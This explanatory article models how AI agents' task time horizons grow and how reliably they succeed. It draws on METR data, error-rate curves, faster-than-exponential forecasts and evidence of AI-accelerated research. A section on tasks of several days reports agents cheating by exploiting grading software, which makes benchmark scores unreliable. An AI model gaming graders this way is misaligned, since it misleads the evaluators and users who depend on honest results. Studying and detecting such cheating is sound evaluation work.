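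Progress looks slower on work inside AI companies. OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate on internal research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. If the risk of failure per unit of time is constant during a task, that risk fell by a factor of ln 0.23 / ln 0.46 = 1.9. It fell by the same factor on tasks of four to eight hours. T50 would then double about every seven and a half months, close to METR's original trend and about half as fast as the recent one.

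In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% success. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply, and that the gap is widening. He attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which automatically scored benchmarks tend to leave out. OpenAI's figures show slower growth than on METR's tasks, but they cover only seven months, which is too short to show that growth has slowed over time. The mix of research tasks may also have changed as the agents improved.

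The data explanation better predicts where models will be weak. It implies that practice on checkable problems won't carry over well to other kinds of work. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. But METR also found similar exponential trends in several fields outside software, starting from very different levels. A shortage of data may therefore limit how well models perform in a field more than how fast they improve.

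### Error floors and better repair

Growth must eventually level off if developers can't remove some errors. If those errors set a floor of e₀ on the error rate per step, T50 can never exceed 0.69/e₀ steps. The table shows an agent whose removable errors start at 1% and halve every period, with and without a floor of 0.05%.

| Halvings of removable errors | Steps at 50% success, no floor | Steps at 50% success, floor of 0.05% |
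|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 66 |
| 2 | 277 | 231 |
| 4 | 1,109 | 616 |
| 6 | 4,436 | 1,056 |
| No limit | no limit | 1,386 |

After two halvings, the horizons differ by less than a fifth, far less than the uncertainty in a typical METR estimate. A floor would become noticeable only once the removable errors had shrunk to about its size, when T50 would already be near half its maximum. METR sees no sign of slowing in its data, so it doesn't fit a curve that levels off. It warns that with data from only the early part of such a curve, small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

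Repair can instead make the horizon grow faster, because T50 depends on the step error rate multiplied by the share of errors the agent doesn't repair. If both halve every period, the rate of unrepaired errors falls to a quarter and the horizon quadruples. With a period of seven months, T50 would double every three and a half months. A doubling time of seven months could therefore shorten to about four if agents began to get steadily better at repair, even if their original error rate kept falling at the same pace.

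Kwa and colleagues name greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes among the main causes of growth in T50, but they didn't measure how much each contributed. Getting better at correcting mistakes cannot keep accelerating the trend by itself. Once the rate of mistakes and the share left uncorrected are both falling steadily, growth is exponential again, at a faster rate than before.

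### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks horizons may grow faster than exponentially. Part of its argument is that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual work that people can, would have an infinite time horizon. A quantity that doubles at fixed intervals never becomes infinite, so the doublings would have to speed up at some point. METR calls this a good argument in its note on the limits of time horizons.

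The group's model has a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. In a simplified version, if the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

$$D + dD + d^2D + \dots = \frac{D}{1-d}$$

With D = 4 months and d = 0.9, T50 becomes infinite after 40 months. With d = 0.95 it takes 80 months, and with d = 1 it never happens. Yet the first three doublings take 10.8 months with d = 0.9 and 12 months with d = 1, a difference that would be hard to detect in METR's data. METR objects that the model's forecasts are highly sensitive to a parameter for which there is little data.

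In Miranda's two-state model, T50 is infinite if the agent can repair every error and does so faster than it makes new ones, but finite if even a tiny share of errors is permanent. T50 can therefore become infinite by some date only if the share of permanent errors reaches zero by then, which repeated halving would never achieve.

People are an awkward example of an infinite horizon, because their success on METR's tasks also falls as tasks get longer. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore defines an agent's horizon as the longest task on which the agent is at least as reliable as the people METR hired. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while T50 doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

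Most of that difference comes from the geometry of the new horizon, which is the point where the agent's success curve crosses the human one. If both curves are log-logistic, with slopes β_A for the agent and β_H for people, each doubling of T50 moves the crossing point by β_A/(β_A − β_H) doublings. If the human curve is 72% as steep as the agent's, that is 3.6 doublings, enough to explain the gap between the two rates. As the slopes become equal, the crossing point can go to infinity even if T50 grows only exponentially. The measure therefore depends heavily on the slope of the human curve, which METR's pay scheme and time limits may have distorted.

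### Testing the claim

METR compared several trends for the time horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. In the product model, T50 follows a hyperbolic curve if the error rate falls by the same number of percentage points each year. If the error rate started at 5% and fell by one point a year, T50 would be 14, 17, 23, 34 and 69 steps, and then infinite.

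METR's comparison ruled out one kind of faster growth, and its data ended before most of the recent speed-up. Moss's later reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found that four growth curves fit the data about equally well, including a steady exponential and a curve that keeps accelerating. Their forecasts differ by years. The 95% interval for reaching a horizon of 125 years was June 2031 to October 2033 with the exponential, and July 2028 to March 2032 with the accelerating curve.

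In 2025, a commenter in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* noted that the faster-than-exponential line published with *AI 2027* put T80 at four hours by the end of that year, while GPT-5's T80 was 25 minutes. The forecast failed, as the best model at the end of 2025 had a T50 of about five hours. METR's T80 estimates are usually at most a quarter of T50, so a T80 of four hours would imply a T50 of at least 16 hours. This counts against that particular line, but a curve that bends later or more gently could still be right.

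Growth could also accelerate because AI systems help build their successors. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes this loop, called recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which a better model does more of the research, so the next model arrives sooner and does more still. Effective inputs in the formula for e would then grow faster and faster, and the doubling time would keep shrinking even if b stayed the same.

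The main evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Rodriguez adds that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

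If a point on the index always corresponds to the same proportional increase in T50, this would halve the doubling time. But a one-time switch from a slower exponential to a faster one would also produce a single change of pace, whereas a lasting feedback loop would produce further increases. The evidence for even this one change depends partly on unreleased models. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could still argue for an unchanged rate and a single jump at Claude Mythos. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR attributed the speed-up to AI.

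### The same trend without falling step errors

In an item-response model, T50 grows exponentially if agents' ability rises steadily and a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of its length. This doesn't require the task to be a chain of steps. The agent could fail for any reason, including a single requirement that it can't meet.

The threshold version of the bottleneck model can produce faster-than-exponential growth without any feedback. If the difficulty of requirements follows a normal distribution, raising the 50% length from 10 requirements to 100 takes a gain in ability of 0.96 standard deviations. The next tenfold increase takes 0.74, and the one after that 0.61. If an agent's ability rose at a constant rate, each tenfold increase would therefore take less time than the one before. If very hard requirements were more common than in a normal distribution, the same steady rise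 in ability could produce exponential or slower growth.

METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that time horizons grow through more than one kind of improvement. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its T50, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A later model could raise T50 by learning to do tasks that GPT-5 always failed, or by becoming more reliable on those it sometimes completed. Only the gain in reliability clearly resembles a fall in random step errors.

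Researchers have measured step error rates on running totals, puzzles and ledgers, but not directly on METR's tasks. The yearly falls in step error rates given above are all calculated from T50, so they can't confirm that falling step errors caused T50 to grow.

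## What the models predict for longer tasks and higher reliability

METR tracks T50, but a user may need an agent that fails only one time in a hundred, or may want to give it work that takes much longer than T50. Predicting success in either case requires a curve that relates success to task length. Suppose an agent has a T50 of 10 hours, a little below METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Three curves fitted to METR's data give similar predictions for this agent on tasks near 10 hours, but very different ones on much shorter or longer tasks.

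### One agent, three curves

Each curve passes through 50% at T50. The formulas on the right give the time horizon for any success rate p.

$$\text{Constant hazard:}\quad P = 2^{-t/T_{50}}, \qquad T_p = T_{50}\,\log_2\tfrac{1}{p}$$

$$\text{Weibull:}\quad P = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}, \qquad T_p = T_{50}\left(\log_2\tfrac{1}{p}\right)^{1/k}$$

$$\text{Log-logistic:}\quad P = \frac{1}{1+(t/T_{50})^{\beta}}, \qquad T_p = T_{50}\left(\tfrac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

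The next table uses k = 0.6, which Ord gives as typical of the agents in METR's data, and a slope β of 0.8, which is about average for METR's recent estimates. All the figures are calculated.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, slope 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T99 | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 2 minutes |
| T90 | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes | 38 minutes |
| T80 | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.8 hours |
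| Success at 1 hour | 93% | 84% | 86% |
| Success at 20 hours | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| Success at 40 hours | 6% | 20% | 25% |
| Success at 80 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 16% |

Between one hour and 20 hours, the Weibull and log-logistic curves stay within three percentage points of each other. Hamilton (2026) likewise found that the two curves nearly coincide where success is between 20% and 80%. At 80 hours, however, one curve predicts almost twice the success rate of the other. Their T99 values differ by a factor of four.

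None of the three models gives the lowest estimate of success at every task length. The constant-hazard model gives the lowest success rate on an 80-hour project but the longest T99, so someone who chose it to avoid overrating agents on long projects would overrate them on short, critical jobs.

The curves differ less in the dates they predict. If T50 keeps doubling every four months and the curve keeps its shape, the constant-hazard model predicts that T99 will reach 10 hours about two years after T50 did. The log-logistic curve predicts a delay of about 2.8 years, and the Weibull curve about 3.4 years. The estimates of T99 today differ 17-fold, but the predicted dates differ by only about 16 months, because the horizon grows 17-fold in that time.

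### Measured gaps between T80 and T50

The three curves put T50 at 3.1, 6.6 and 5.7 times T80. In Kwa and colleagues' first estimates, T50 was four to six times T80. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists newer estimates, taken from METR's data file in October 2026. The last column is calculated from them.

| Model | T50 | T80 | T50 divided by T80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
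| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

METR reports the T50 of Mythos Preview only as "at least 16 hours", so the ratio of its T50 to its T80 is at least 5.2. The file had no T80 for any newer frontier model.

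All six ratios are well above the 3.1 expected under a constant hazard, and most are close to the ratios for the other two curves. But METR reads T80 off the same fitted curve as T50, so results on long tasks also affect T80. METR notes that an agent's T80 can fall when the agent improves on tasks it completes only 20% of the time. The improvement flattens the curve, which then crosses 80% at a shorter task length even though the agent has become no worse at short tasks.

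The ratio of T50 to T80 can depend heavily on the analysis. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR originally estimated a T50 of 4 hours 49 minutes and a T80 of 27 minutes on its old suite, a ratio of almost 11. The current ratio is 6. METR has since enlarged the suite and corrected a fitting mistake that, according to Barry's March note for METR, had generally lowered T80. This may explain part of the mismatch between the two horizons that puzzled Ord.

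The high ratio for Opus 4.6 also looks fragile, because a handful of failures on short, easy tasks accounts for much of the gap between T50 and T80. When Barry changed those failures to successes, T50 fell to nine hours and T80 almost doubled, to over two hours. The ratio would then be at most 4.5.

For recent models, Barry's alternative curves lowered T50 by up to 35% and raised T80 by up to 100%. He then tried to correct for errors in the human times by adding more error to the data and extrapolating back to zero error. After this correction, four curves gave similar results for Opus 4.6, with T50 between 6.8 and 7.9 hours and T80 between 74 and 90 minutes, so T50 was five to six times T80. Barry warns against relying on these numbers because the size of the correction is very uncertain.

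T80 also depends on which tasks it describes. In Moss's model, as Zhao summarises it, T80 differs by a factor of about ten between average and randomly chosen tasks, although Barry's estimates cast doubt on a gap that large. A manager who can tell which jobs suit an agent can safely hand over longer ones than someone who assigns whatever comes next.

### Reliability of 99%

To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, an evaluator needs to run it on about 300 different tasks without a failure. Showing 99.9% reliability requires about 3,000. METR's entire suite has 228 tasks of varying lengths.

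The tasks would also have to be short. For the agent with a T50 of 10 hours, T99 is between 31 seconds and nine minutes under the three curves. METR's single-question tasks don't measure how reliably an agent carries out 30 seconds of work inside a larger project.

According to Ord, T99 in Hamilton's fits was a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the log-logistic, a much wider gap than the fourfold one in the table. The size of the gap depends on the fitted shapes. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that the data don't favour either. Hamilton estimates that if failure rates are around 0.01%, distinguishing the curves would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

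All three curves assume that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. Barry tested a version of the log-logistic curve that levels off at 99.5%, since people fail trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts. It predicted left-out tasks about as well as the original. For the agent in the table, this ceiling would hardly change T50 or T80, but it would cut T99 from two minutes to 48 seconds. T99.9 would not exist, because the agent would fail at least one task in 200 however short the tasks were. Faulty tasks also put a ceiling on benchmark scores. If one task in 50 has a broken grader that rejects every answer, even a perfect agent scores only 98% and has no measurable T99.

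### Tasks of several days

Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours. At 20 hours, the three curves predict success rates of 25%, 35% and 36%. If an agent usually gets the same result each time it attempts a task, the five longest tasks provide little more than five observations, and the measured success rate has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. METR has no tasks that could test the predictions at 80 hours, which range from 0.4% to 16%.

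METR's estimates of how long the longest tasks take humans are probably too high, because the largest values in a set of noisy estimates tend to be ones that random errors pushed up. Barry thinks this inflates T50 for the most capable models. But capping every task at eight hours lowered recent models' T50 by 10% to 15%, so a few badly overestimated tasks can't account for the long horizons.

Cheating is a larger source of uncertainty. Some agents pass without doing the work, for example by exploiting the grading software. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people review before the scores become final.

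For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating. Metavert gives the three T50 estimates from METR's June 2026 report. The last column shows the values calculated from each estimate using the log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | T50 | Calculated success at 80 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | about 11.3 hours | 17% |
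| Excluded | about 71 hours | 48% |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | more than 73% |

METR considers none of the three estimates robust. For someone deciding whether to delegate work, a faked result is a failure, so the first row is the relevant one. That estimate may still understate what the model can do, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. Excluding the runs with cheating assumes that they were no harder than the rest, which is doubtful if the model cheats mainly when it gets stuck.

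The problem affects more than one model. According to Metavert's summary of a May 2026 METR report, reviewers judged that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. The title of METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, ends with "are getting harder to measure".

### How real work differs

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel, limits the agent's resources or takes place in a changing environment. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones. Performance improved at a similar rate on both kinds, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. But even the messiest tasks were scored automatically, so these results are weak evidence about work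 without automatic scoring.

An unclear goal lowers success on tasks of every length, because an agent that misunderstands the request fails however well it works afterwards. Suppose the agent with a T50 of 10 hours misunderstands one request in ten, and otherwise follows the log-logistic curve. Its T50 falls only to 7.6 hours, but its T80 falls from 1.8 hours to 45 minutes, and its success rate stays below 90% at every task length. Asking a question first could prevent many of these failures, but agents can't ask anyone for clarification in METR's tasks.

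Late feedback makes mistakes harder to repair. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled when they had no clear feedback on whether they were on track, and when they had to seek out relevant information themselves. For example, an agent that writes a new price list might learn that customers dislike it only three months later, long after finishing the task.

An agent can't always start a task over, so for some steps only the success rate on the first attempt matters. A colleague may change the request halfway through, or act on a wrong answer before the agent corrects it. Some actions also can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a confidential document to the wrong client.

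METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when people assess their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes a similar problem at OpenAI, where work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. Success at OpenAI also varied by type of task, which a single curve for "research" would hide. Between August and October 2026, its agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

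Naam estimates T80 on real work at about nine minutes for Google's agents and 16 minutes for OpenAI's. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. He compares these with T80 values that are 41 and 33 times as long, but those are extrapolated from general benchmark scores because METR has not measured T80 for the newest models. Part of the gap comes from the human times, because company staff know their own projects and work faster. Naam estimates this difference at up to tenfold, which would still leave a factor of three or four.

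### Forecasting for a particular workflow

A company that wants to know how an agent will do on its own work can measure success directly. It needs a sample of real tasks of the same kind at several lengths, measured by how long they take the people who normally do them. It should decide beforehand what counts as success. The natural standard is work the company would accept without corrections, with cheating counted as failure.

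Repeating runs shows whether failures recur, but it is no substitute for more tasks. With n tasks and r runs of each, the standard error of the average success rate p is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{(\text{pass}^2 - p^2) + (p-\text{pass}^2)/r}{n}}$$

The first term in the numerator comes from differences between tasks, and running each task more times doesn't reduce it. Suppose p is 80% and pass^2 is 72%. With 100 runs in total, running 50 tasks twice each gives a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, while running 20 tasks five times each gives 6.9. Two runs per task are enough to estimate pass^2, and the values here imply that a retry after a failure succeeds 40% of the time.

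The next step is to fit several curves to the results and compare their predictions. The table uses invented results for tasks that take up to four hours.

| Task length | Measured | Constant hazard (half-life 4 hours) | Weibull (k = 0.66) | Log-logistic (slope 0.77) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 86% | 92% | 86% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 78% | 84% | 78% | 78% |
| 2 hours | 68% | 71% | 68% | 68% |
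| 4 hours | 55% | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| 8 hours | – | 25% | 38% | 42% |
| 40 hours | – | 0.1% | 6% | 17% |

The constant-hazard model fits worst, but with 50 tasks at each length, run twice, the gaps between its predictions and the results are small enough to be chance. Testing the curves on tasks left out of the fit, as Barry did, is a fairer comparison, though it may still not show which curve fits best.

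In that case the company can use the curves only where they agree. All three put T80 between 52 and 77 minutes, and the company has measured success on both sides of that range. For an eight-hour task, it can forecast only a range of success rates, from 25% to 42%. For a 40-hour task, the data don't support a useful forecast, so the company would have to test longer tasks or divide the work into parts that someone checks. The data also don't support a useful estimate of T99, which the curves put anywhere from half a minute to three and a half minutes, well below the shortest task tested.
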